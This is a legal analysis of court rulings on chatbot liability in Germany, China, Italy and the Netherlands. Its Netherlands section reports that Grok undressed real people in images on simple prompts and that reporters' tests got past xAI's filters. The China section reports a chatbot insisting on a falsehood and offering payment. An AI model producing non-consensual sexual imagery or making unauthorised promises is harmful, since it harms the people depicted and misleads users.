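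Aesthetify also cited the 2013 autocomplete ruling, on which Google relied in Munich. The Hamm judges held that the rules on indirect interferers no longer apply to this kind of unfair-competition claim and that, in any case, the chatbot was not a third party whose wrongdoing the clinic had failed to prevent. Aesthetify was therefore liable for its chatbot's false answers even before anyone complained. Munich Regional Court I had left this point open for Google's AI Overviews, so the Hamm ruling is stricter, although it concerns a company's statements about itself.

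The company finally argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles on the website. The judges knew of no general experience that supported this. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, because machines seem less prone to error. They added that if its customers distrusted chatbots, Aesthetify would hardly have installed one. They did not decide whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

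### Strict liability and the further appeal

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as possible signs that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. This is a fair description of a German injunction, which does not require fault, but the same cannot be assumed for damages. The Canadian decision formally required negligence, although Rivers inferred it very readily.

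The article also describes the Hamm ruling as holding the two doctors liable, but the order is addressed to their company. The order carries the same penalties as the Munich order against Google, so the only penalty the doctors themselves risk is custody, and only if the company disobeys.

The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution of chatbot answers raised new legal questions. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final. The Federal Court of Justice could therefore rule on a company's chatbot before it rules on AI Overviews.

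### China: a campus that did not exist and a promise to pay

On 29 June 2025, a user in China asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a college in Yunnan province. The app gave him false information about one of the college's campuses. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the college's website, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, a court in eastern China for online disputes.

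He sued, but asked for only 9,999 yuan. He claimed that the false information had caused him to miss his chance to apply, and that he had spent time and money checking it and pursuing his rights. The court dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The fullest account is by Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an in the *People's Court Daily* (*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, 2026), whose title describes the case as China's first infringement suit over an AI "hallucination". The court publicised its reasoning at the end of December 2025 but had not published the judgment by February 2026 (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, 2026), so lawyers in other countries have been working from summaries.

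### Why the promise did not bind the company

A contract or promise normally requires a declaration of intent, meaning that a person shows they want to be legally bound. The judges held that the chatbot could not make one for itself, because Chinese law does not recognise AI as a legal person. They also gave four reasons why its words were not the company's declaration:

- Without legal personality, the chatbot could not serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
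- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate the terms of such a promise.
- Neither common understanding nor business custom yet gave the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer.
- Nothing suggested that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what its model produced.

The second and fourth reasons would allow a different result in other cases. A shop that sets up an AI agent to negotiate discounts intends to make offers through it, and could hardly refuse to honor a price after the customer had accepted it. The third reason may also weaken with time, as the word "yet" suggests. If people get used to making binding arrangements with companies' AI agents, relying on what an agent says will become more reasonable.

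The result was sensible on these facts. The offer came in the middle of an argument, was unrelated to any company policy, and was worth ten times what the user later demanded. Apart from suing, he does not seem to have acted on it.

### A service, and therefore a fault standard

The user could still win if the company was liable for the false information. Chinese law imposes liability without fault for defective products, but for most other harm, Article 1165 of the Civil Code requires the claimant to show that the defendant was at fault. The judges therefore had to decide whether the chatbot was a product or a service.

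The judges called the chatbot a service, partly because of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which Chinese government agencies issued in 2023. This argument is not very strong by itself, since a regulation can use the word "service" without settling who is liable for harm. But the judges also had practical reasons. A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use that an inspector could test it for, and its answers are not usually dangerous in the way that explosives are. The company could not sufficiently predict or control what the model would write. The judges also feared that liability without fault would burden the industry too heavily.

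A judge of the court defended this choice in a comment published with Song and Wu's article. He argued that strict liability at an early stage of the technology could have a chilling effect, whereas a fault standard lets courts raise their expectations as the technology improves. The weakness of this approach is that users bear the losses from errors that even a careful developer cannot avoid. Some of these losses may be serious for a single user, although a developer could spread them over millions of customers.

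### The duties of care

The court then set out what a careful provider must do. The provider has a strict duty regarding content that the law prohibits, and Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a second comment that it is at fault as soon as its system produces such content. If content is merely inaccurate, the provider must make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy but does not have to guarantee it.

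To make those efforts, the provider must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and add an immediate, explicit warning when a question involves major interests. It must also use industry-standard technical measures, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. According to CTILS, the court expects more of services for healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

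This standard was shaped by Article 4(5) of the 2023 Interim Measures, which requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. The judges read this as a duty to make an effort, since it does not require correct answers. They also counted in the developer's favour that its model had passed the security filings and assessments required by the state. Such a filing is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can be politically and technically secure and still be wrong about a college. But a developer in China can now expect that complying with public rules will help it somewhat in private lawsuits.

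The company had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, where a notice told users to treat the content as reference only and check it carefully. It also used retrieval-augmented generation. The judges found these measures sufficient. One could object that choosing a college is the kind of major decision for which the court wanted a special warning, and that the app shows the same general notice whatever the user asks about.

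The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless. The user offered no evidence that he had missed an application or spent money, and the judges found that the false answer had not materially influenced his decision.

### Limits of the Hangzhou ruling

The ruling is a first-instance judgment, so other Chinese courts do not have to follow it. Some English-language coverage makes it sound broader, such as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, which describes it as setting a precedent.

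The ruling also offers little guidance on cases where a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal. The user claimed a purely economic loss, so the judges required a breach of duty before they would find the company's conduct unlawful. They contrasted this with violations of absolute rights, such as property and personality rights. For false personal information, Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, proposes that courts presume fault where the defendant processes personal data. The developer would then have to prove that it was careful, which would bring Chinese law closer to the German rulings on reputation.

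Chinese courts have also ruled against AI companies. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, points to cases about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, in which platforms let users upload pictures of the character and train models that produced lookalikes. The courts held the platforms liable for contributing to copyright infringement. Liang expects judges to demand more of a company the more it controls an output and profits from it. On that view, the Hangzhou developer won mainly because it had little control over one answer among millions.

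### How far the three rulings conflict

All three rulings start from the premise that a chatbot is not a legal person. In Canada and Germany this made the company responsible, because the chatbot could not be, while in China it helped the company, because a chatbot without legal personality could not make a promise on its behalf. These results are compatible, since a company can be free of an obligation it never accepted and still have to compensate a customer it carelessly misled. Rivers did not hold that Air Canada had promised Moffatt a refund, although the award came close to what such a promise would have been worth.

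Moffatt won and the Chinese user lost partly because only Moffatt could prove a loss. He had paid for two tickets and had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice. The Chinese user discovered the error himself and could not show that it had caused him any loss, so he would also have lost in British Columbia, where a claimant must prove both reliance and loss. But the Hangzhou judges also found that the company was not at fault, so under their reasoning he would have lost even if he had proved a loss.

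The companies' roles explain more. Air Canada and Aesthetify were deployers whose chatbots answered questions about their own business. They had the correct information and could predict the most important questions, so Air Canada, for example, could check what its chatbot said about refunds. The Chinese developer offered a chatbot that would discuss anything, including thousands of colleges with which it had no connection, and no developer can check every possible answer in advance.

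The subject of the user's question may matter more than whether the company developed the chatbot or only deployed it. A developer whose chatbot misstates the price of the developer's own subscription is in the same position as Air Canada. A hotel that puts a general-purpose chatbot on its website has little control over what the chatbot tells guests about medieval history. The Hangzhou judges' argument about control would probably not have protected Aesthetify, which only had to prevent false answers about two of its own doctors.

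Neither the Canadian nor the German ruling addressed the liability of an outside company that built the chatbot. Aesthetify's contractor was not a defendant, and the Canadian decision does not mention any supplier to Air Canada. An American court might have to consider both the chatbot's developer and the business that used it, because a 2025 California law prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision on a case like Moffatt's.

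The judges seem to disagree most about warnings. In Hangzhou, notices in the app helped to show that the developer was not at fault, and in *Walters* warnings were one reason an American judge did not consider the output defamatory. Rivers, by contrast, saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another, and the Hamm judges did not believe that consumers generally distrust AI. But neither Rivers nor the Hamm judges had to assess a conspicuous notice beside the chatbot. Air Canada relied on a link to the correct page, and Aesthetify on what people supposedly know about AI.

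The remaining disagreement is about how much scepticism a company may expect of its users. The Hangzhou judge wrote in his comment that people should treat a chatbot as an aid to writing and searching, never as an authority. The Hamm judges thought that patients do in fact trust it. A notice telling patients to check the doctors' qualifications themselves might have been enough under the Hangzhou judge's view, but under the Hamm judges' view it would have to be prominent enough to counter a confident "yes" followed by the offer of an appointment.

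## Italy: the annulled data protection fine against OpenAI

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. The judge was reviewing a regulator's demands, whereas judges in the German, American, Canadian and Chinese cases decided what to demand of companies whose AI systems had produced false or harmful statements. She annulled the Garante's demands without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law, because the company had established itself in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had issued a final decision on data protection during ChatGPT's launch.

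### The order of March 2023 and what OpenAI changed

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT there.

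The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts that the order covered much more than the bug. OpenAI had not told people that it trained its models on their data, and it did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI had also not identified a legal basis for the training. The GDPR allows the use of personal data on six such grounds, including consent, a contract, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh.

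On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The main changes did not all reach the same users:

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did | Who was covered |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data for training | Published a new privacy policy and help pages | Anyone visiting its website |
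| Let people object to this use, even if they do not use ChatGPT | Offered an online form | Users in Europe |
| Correct false personal data, or erase it if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by email or form, but was still researching how to correct data | Anyone who sent a request |
| Ask users their age | Blocked users who gave an age under 13, and asked older minors to confirm their parents' consent | No country limit mentioned |
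| Verify users' ages | Hired an outside company, Yoti | Users in Italy only |

The Garante had required the objection form only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered it elsewhere too. It limited the most intrusive change, age verification, to Italy. Yoti estimated a user's age from a selfie, scanned an identity document or checked a credit card, and told OpenAI only the result.

There is good evidence that the order caused some of these changes. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that people who did not use ChatGPT could not opt out of having their data used for training until the Garante intervened, and that measures from that period had become part of how the company worked. OpenAI had reason to appear cooperative because it was trying to avoid a fine, but the dates support its account.

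Other changes were already under way. OpenAI had offered users an opt-out form since February 2023 and had revised its privacy policy a week before the bug. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with an age verification system "within weeks", but at that stage OpenAI only asked users how old they were, and it did not choose Yoti to verify their ages until September.

### Decision 755

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024 and imposed the fine on 2 November, in its Decision 755. The €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, had three parts:

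- €9 million for failing to identify a legal basis before launch, to inform people properly and to check ages.
- €5.68 million for failing to carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.
- €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.

More than a third of the fine concerned a publicity campaign. The Garante had wanted OpenAI to tell Italians on radio, television, in newspapers and online that it had probably collected their data, and to agree the content with the regulator in advance. Instead, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper, placed notices in two, put up a web page and proposed a video, all without the Garante's prior approval. Decision 755 ordered a new six-month campaign.

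The decision would have made it fairly clear to other developers that they must settle and document their legal basis before releasing a product in Europe. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected so many users. The Garante replied that data protection law applies from launch, however successful the product becomes.

The Garante left it to the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest, the legal basis OpenAI eventually chose for training, was valid. It also left that authority the complaint that ChatGPT produced false statements about people, and no part of the fine was for an AI output.

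### How an Irish office decided the case

OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome. Filing the challenge had already put the campaign order on hold when, on 21 March 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, in Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision. She accepted OpenAI's first argument, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide, and did not examine the other nine.

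That argument rested on the GDPR's "one-stop-shop". Each national authority normally supervises the use of personal data in its own country. But if a company has an establishment in the EU and its activities affect people in several member states, the authority where it has its main or only establishment takes the lead, and the company deals only with that authority. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board settles any disputes.

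OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. It founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had sent its charges, but it did not reach a decision until almost nine months later.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. For example, in March 2023 OpenAI had missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. The Garante had kept the cases about such completed violations and sent those about continuing ones to Ireland.

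Colla relied on a 2019 opinion in which the Board advised that if a company establishes itself in the EU during a proceeding, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first one has already reached a final decision. The Board described the problem as concerning "mainly" continuing violations, which the Garante read as excluding completed ones. Colla thought that the choice of "mainly" rather than "only" showed that completed violations were covered too.

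A single adverb in a non-binding opinion is weak support for annulling a €15 million fine. Her practical argument is better. Whether a violation has ended is part of the substance of a case, so under the Garante's approach an authority might have to decide the substance before it knew whether it had the power to. The Garante's own reasoning illustrates the difficulty. It classified OpenAI's failure to inform people as complete on launch day, but described it as lasting from November 2022 to March 2023 when assessing its seriousness.

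Colla acknowledged that the one-stop-shop has exceptions for purely local cases and urgent measures, though neither applied to the fine. The exception for urgent measures matters because the 2023 emergency order changed ChatGPT more than the fine did. The Garante could still issue such an order against a company based in Ireland, but the order could last no more than three months.

### Can companies choose their regulator?

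The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, informed people properly and should have checked users' ages. In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up these questions. The lawyers Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga are less confident in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They find Colla's reasoning unpersuasive and fear that nobody can now punish what OpenAI did before it came to Ireland, as PPC Land (2026) reports. Colla clearly assumed that Ireland could take over the whole case, but an Italian judge cannot decide that for the Irish authority. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle the point.

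They also warn that other companies could copy the sequence. A developer could launch in Europe without an establishment, wait to see which authorities investigate, and then open an office in the country whose regulator it prefers. Every case without a final decision would move there. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country and the speed of recognition as a "strategic lever" for managing risk.

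It is uncertain whether OpenAI acted for this reason. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the move as an effort to reduce friction with European regulators. But OpenAI founded the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. Its new privacy policy, dated December 2023, was due to take effect on 15 February 2024, so the company apparently chose that date before it received the formal charges.

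Critics worry partly because they distrust the Irish authority. The privacy organisation noyb complains that companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines Ireland imposed on large technology firms, according to PPC Land (2026). That figure is weak evidence of leniency, because billions of euros in fines are still under appeal. Delay is a more serious concern. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority for declining to investigate matters raised in a May 2018 complaint about Meta.

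The main argument for a single lead authority is that it prevents conflicting orders. OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that European regulators had no common position on age verification. If Italy had required identity documents while another country prohibited collecting them, OpenAI would have needed a different version of ChatGPT for each country. Colla also noted that a clear rule reduces the risk that two authorities claim the lead, or that none does.

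A lead authority can also obtain changes for the whole EU. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and objection forms. Also in 2024, the Irish authority took X to court, and X agreed to permanently stop using such posts to train Grok. The Garante, by contrast, obtained age checks only for Italy.

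These are good reasons for having one authority decide how ChatGPT must work in future. They are less convincing for a fine over past conduct, because a fine does not require a company to design its product in a particular way. If several countries had fined OpenAI over the launch, it would have owed more money but would not have received incompatible instructions.

### The appeal and the Irish authority

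The Garante could challenge the judgment before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. No appeal was public by early December 2026, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment. Italian procedure normally allows six months to appeal, so the deadline has probably passed, though the Garante may have appealed without announcing it. In the Garante notice, the regulator describes the removal of Decision 755 from its website as temporary, which suggests that it had not given up when it posted the notice.

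The Irish Data Protection Commission has not announced a formal inquiry into OpenAI, although the Garante and other authorities have sent it their files. It has dealt with at least one individual complaint about the company, lodged in the Netherlands, and its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) documents the settlement and withdrawal. By contrast, in February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a formal inquiry into X over sexualised images made with Grok.

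### False statements as inaccurate personal data

The complaint about false statements, which the Garante sent to Ireland, raises much the same problem as the defamation suits, but under different rules. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors promptly. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when a company has used it unlawfully. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

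Someone asking for a correction under the GDPR does not have to prove that the company was at fault, that anyone believed the statement or that it caused a loss. Mark Walters, the radio host who lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia, would not have had to prove any of this in a GDPR request.

The best-known complaint of this kind concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen had never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it more believable and clearly identified him.

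In March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, which applies the GDPR although Norway is not in the EU. The organization asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

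The one-stop-shop also affects this case. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary did not make the decisions about ChatGPT alone. If the Norwegian authority disagreed, it would have to let the Irish authority lead the case. It is unclear whether any authority has since decided the complaint.

OpenAI's general defence is that it warns users about errors and never presented ChatGPT as a reliable source of facts. This has some legal relevance because, under the GDPR, how accurate data must be depends on the purpose for which a company uses it. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board accepted that OpenAI's purpose was to train a language model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but thought users would probably take the answers as accurate. It concluded that OpenAI should explain how unreliable the answers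 are, but that doing so would not release it from the duty of accuracy. On this view, a warning helps a developer less than it did in Georgia or Hangzhou.

Under Article 79 of the GDPR, people who do not want to wait for a regulator can sue a company in the courts where they live. The one-stop-shop, which concentrates regulators' powers over OpenAI in Dublin, does not apply to courts. A German or Dutch court could therefore rule on a false ChatGPT answer while the Irish authority was still considering a similar complaint, and national courts could reach different conclusions.

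### Correcting a fact inside a trained model

A company can correct a customer database by overwriting the wrong entry, but a language model has no such entry. During training, software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. The model's statements about a person depend on many parameters together, and the same parameters also help it write about other people and subjects.

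Probably no web page had called Holmen a murderer, so there may not even have been a false source to delete. The model may have had little information about him and filled the gap with details typical of news reports about family killings. Removing the pages that did mention him from the training data would not necessarily help, because a model trained on less information about a person may fill in more details this way.

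OpenAI described two remedies to the Garante. Where possible, it fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of the right answer. If that does not work, it filters the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

Fine-tuning may correct the answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" but not the answer to a question about crimes in his home town. It can also alter other answers, and the developer may have to repeat it for the next model. A filter is more dependable but cruder, since it leaves the model unchanged and can suppress true information. OpenAI has blocked some people's names altogether. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person.

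Letting the system look up current web pages before it answers prevents some errors, and seems to have done so for Holmen. It works less well for people with little information about them online, and a system can still confuse two people or companies when it has retrieved the right pages, as Google's AI Overviews have done.

The Garante allowed for these limits in 2023, when it told OpenAI to erase data that it could not correct. But it did not say whether a filter counts as erasure. If the law covers only what users see, a filter that reliably blocks the accusation is enough. If the false data must also disappear from the model, as noyb argues, OpenAI might have to retrain it at great expense, and the new model might still invent something else about the same person.

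## The Netherlands: the case over Grok's sexualised images

In March 2026 a Dutch foundation used the GDPR against xAI in court while the Irish data protection authority was still investigating X. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands. The foundation told the press that the order applied worldwide, but its text is narrower. xAI says it had already introduced worldwide restrictions in January, before the foundation first wrote to it.

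### What Grok could produce

Offlimits, an Amsterdam foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued three companies, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026). xAI develops Grok. X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, runs the social network X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, and X Corp., in Texas, runs it everywhere else. People can use Grok in its own app, on its website or within X.

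Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures on the network with Grok. Simple prompts such as "remove her clothes" could produce sexualised images of real people, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Not every sexualised image is illegal, so these figures are not counts of violations of the law.

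### Did xAI's safeguards work?

Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February and served its summons on 24 February. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that Grok did not permit users to make intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. They said xAI had strengthened its filters for images of children around 4 January, and had restricted images of real people in revealing clothes worldwide since at least 20 January.

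On 9 March, after a meeting with the lawyers, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a man, and Grok made a video of him undressing. xAI did not dispute that Grok had done this without checking whether he consented. The judge wrote that the companies had sent their categorical denial the same day, although the judgment dates the quoted letter to 6 March. The error hardly matters, because the companies repeated the denial at the hearing on 12 March.

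The evidence about children was weaker. Offlimits submitted images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised, but the judge could not establish that it showed a minor and left its legal status open. The judge still doubted xAI's safeguards, partly because the company had contradicted itself by saying both that Grok could not produce such material and that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance.

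xAI had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, because such prompts are illegal. This is a real difficulty for developers, since a test of the safeguard may itself produce criminal material. But a company that has not run the test cannot be certain of the result.

xAI had repeated Offlimits' prompts in the version of Grok built into X, which refused them. The judge did not find this sufficient, and noted that the January measures apparently did not cover the separate app. A refusal in one version says little about the others.

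Tests by Reuters journalists, which the judgment does not mention, support the judge's doubts. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January, and in 29 of 43 attempts on 27 and 28 January, a week after the worldwide restrictions supposedly began. The samples were small, and the reporters did not ask for full nudity. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time they were given the same or nearly identical requests, so a stricter design was possible.

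### Why a foundation could sue

Section 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation sue to protect the similar interests of other people if its articles of association cover those interests and it safeguards them adequately. The requirements are lighter for a foundation with a non-commercial aim. Offlimits did not ask for damages, and the judge did not require it to name victims or show how many people it represented.

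The foundation also had to try to settle the matter by consultation before suing. The companies argued that it had not tried hard enough. The judge disagreed, because the companies had not answered the foundation's February letter until well after the summons, and Offlimits had then accepted their invitation to meet.

In its summons, Offlimits (2026) said it wanted an interim ruling because full collective proceedings in one of its earlier cases had taken more than two years, even though it had asked only for an injunction. The Amsterdam judgment came 50 days after Offlimits' first letter to xAI. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were too slow.

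### Jurisdiction and applicable law

The judge needed a separate basis for jurisdiction over each company and each kind of image:

| Company | Undressing images of real people | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | GDPR | Dutch procedural law, because the claims were closely connected |
| X's Irish company | GDPR | Brussels I Regulation, because the alleged damage occurred in the Netherlands |
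| X Corp. | Dutch procedural law, because the claims were closely connected | The same rule, but the judge later denied jurisdiction over the order Offlimits wanted |

The GDPR applied to xAI and the Irish company because their own privacy policies named them as controllers, the companies that decide how and why to use personal data. The judge applied Article 79, which lets people sue where they live, and treated Offlimits itself as the person concerned, which is odd for a foundation. Offlimits had made a better argument in its summons, citing several Dutch rulings that an organisation representing victims can sue wherever the victims could.

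The judge also applied different laws to the two kinds of image. An undressing image uses a real person's data, and the judge held that making one without consent breaches the GDPR, but did not say which article. Sexual images of invented children may contain no personal data. For those, the judge applied the general Dutch rule on unlawful acts, Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, which also covers conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour. Both sides had assumed that Dutch law applied, and the judge treated this as a choice of Dutch law.

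Offlimits had also invoked criminal law and the Digital Services Act, but the judge did not rely on either. The judge also did not have to weigh the ban against freedom of expression, because the companies said they wanted to prevent these images too. The judgment therefore offers little guidance on images that a developer would defend as satire or art.

### The user's responsibility

xAI argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. Hamburg Regional Court had held xAI directly liable for a false text that Grok posted, whereas the Amsterdam judge called the company an "internet intermediary" and issued an injunction anyway.

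This description doesn't fit Grok well, because Grok makes the pictures itself. The judge also found it plausible that the companies were culpably contributing to a climate of online abuse, which sounds much like a finding of liability. But leaving the question open made a quick ruling easier, and the answer would matter mainly to a victim seeking damages.

xAI has continued to emphasise the user's role. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first such suit, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*. That suit is compatible with the Amsterdam ruling, which does not exempt users from liability.

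### What the judge ordered

The judgment contains four prohibitions:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images using a function that partly or wholly undresses people without their explicit consent, if those people live in the Netherlands.
- xAI may not produce, distribute, offer, publicly display or possess sexual images in the Netherlands using a function that generates child sexual abuse material, as Dutch law defines it.
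- X's Irish company may not offer Grok on X while Grok violates either of these bans.
- X Corp. may not offer Grok on X while Grok violates the ban on undressing people who live in the Netherlands.

Each company also had to confirm to Offlimits in writing how it had complied. A company that disobeys the order owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million, so the three companies together could owe at most €30 million.

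The orders took effect immediately, even if the companies appealed. They set no deadline for the written confirmation, although Jahangir reports one of ten working days from service of the judgment. Offlimits had requested that period in its summons.

The court did not grant all of Offlimits' claims in full, although Offlimits (2026) announced that it had. The judge added the €10 million limits and refused to make X Corp.'s use of Grok depend on the ban on child sexual abuse material. X Corp. does not offer X in the Netherlands, and the judge held that a Dutch court cannot rule on images of fictional people that circulate abroad. Offlimits had also asked for a ban on undressing people "at least" if they lived in the Netherlands, but the judge left out "at least", so the ban protects only Dutch residents.

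It is less clear whether xAI's safeguards must be perfect. The judge wrote that the companies would owe nothing if they made the images impossible to generate, as they said they had. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the order similarly strictly, as a ban on offering Grok on X while anyone can still exploit it to make illicit content. Read literally, the order could cost xAI €100,000 for one successful attempt to get around Grok's filters, however good they were. A court asked to enforce the penalty might be more lenient, but the judgment does not mention an exception for images made by determined users.

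### Does the ban apply worldwide?

The summary above the Dutch text of Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026) describes a ban on images of people who live in the Netherlands and on making and distributing images there. Offlimits nevertheless said that the ruling "applies worldwide", because Grok does not check where the people in its images live. It had told the court in its summons that its claims concerned only the Netherlands.

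The two statements can be reconciled. If a user in Texas uses Grok to undress a woman from Utrecht in a photo, xAI violates the order, because the judge held that the damage occurs in the Netherlands even when the image circulates elsewhere. Geoblocking users in the Netherlands would therefore not be enough. xAI would not violate the order if the woman lived in Toronto, but a face does not show where somebody lives. xAI can therefore comply reliably only by blocking the function for everyone or verifying the consent of each person shown.

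The order is therefore likely to lead to a worldwide block, though the judge did not require one. xAI could instead risk a less complete solution. Offlimits would have to discover a violation and show that the person lived in the Netherlands, and xAI knows the most it could have to pay.

### What xAI changed, and where

xAI and X announced most of their known changes in January. Some applied everywhere and others only in certain countries:

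| Date in 2026 | Change, according to X or xAI | Where |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children | No country limit mentioned |
| About 9 January | Image generation through Grok's account on X for paying users only | No country limit mentioned |
| 14 January | Grok's account no longer edits photos to show real people in revealing clothes | Worldwide |
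| 14 January | Grok's account and Grok within X no longer generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear | Only where such images are illegal |
| By 20 January | Tighter restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothes, including on Grok's website | Worldwide |

On 14 January, X announced both a worldwide block and a geoblock, which are easy to confuse. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* correctly reports that X blocked altered photos everywhere, but newly generated images only where they were illegal. X did not publish a list of those countries, though TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one.

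If the 6 March letter from xAI's lawyers is accurate, xAI replaced the geoblock with worldwide restrictions within a week. The letter is the main evidence, and it was written to avoid an injunction. The Reuters tests suggest that any such restrictions were far from complete.

The judgment cannot have caused changes that xAI made two months earlier. Government pressure is a much better explanation. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, announced an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed on 14 January, the day of X's main announcement. The European Commission had also criticised xAI sharply, and there was a public outcry. These events came too close together to show which mattered most.

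Neither xAI nor X is known to have announced a worldwide change after the judgment that it attributed to the Dutch court. In April X said that it prohibited users from "using our tools to undress real people". International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* links this statement to an NBC report, not to the judgment. A rule for users is also little evidence of what the software will refuse to do. In June the magazine WIRED found sexualised deepfakes on Grok's website, which disappeared after the magazine asked about them. The images may have been old, so they do not prove that Grok could still make new ones.

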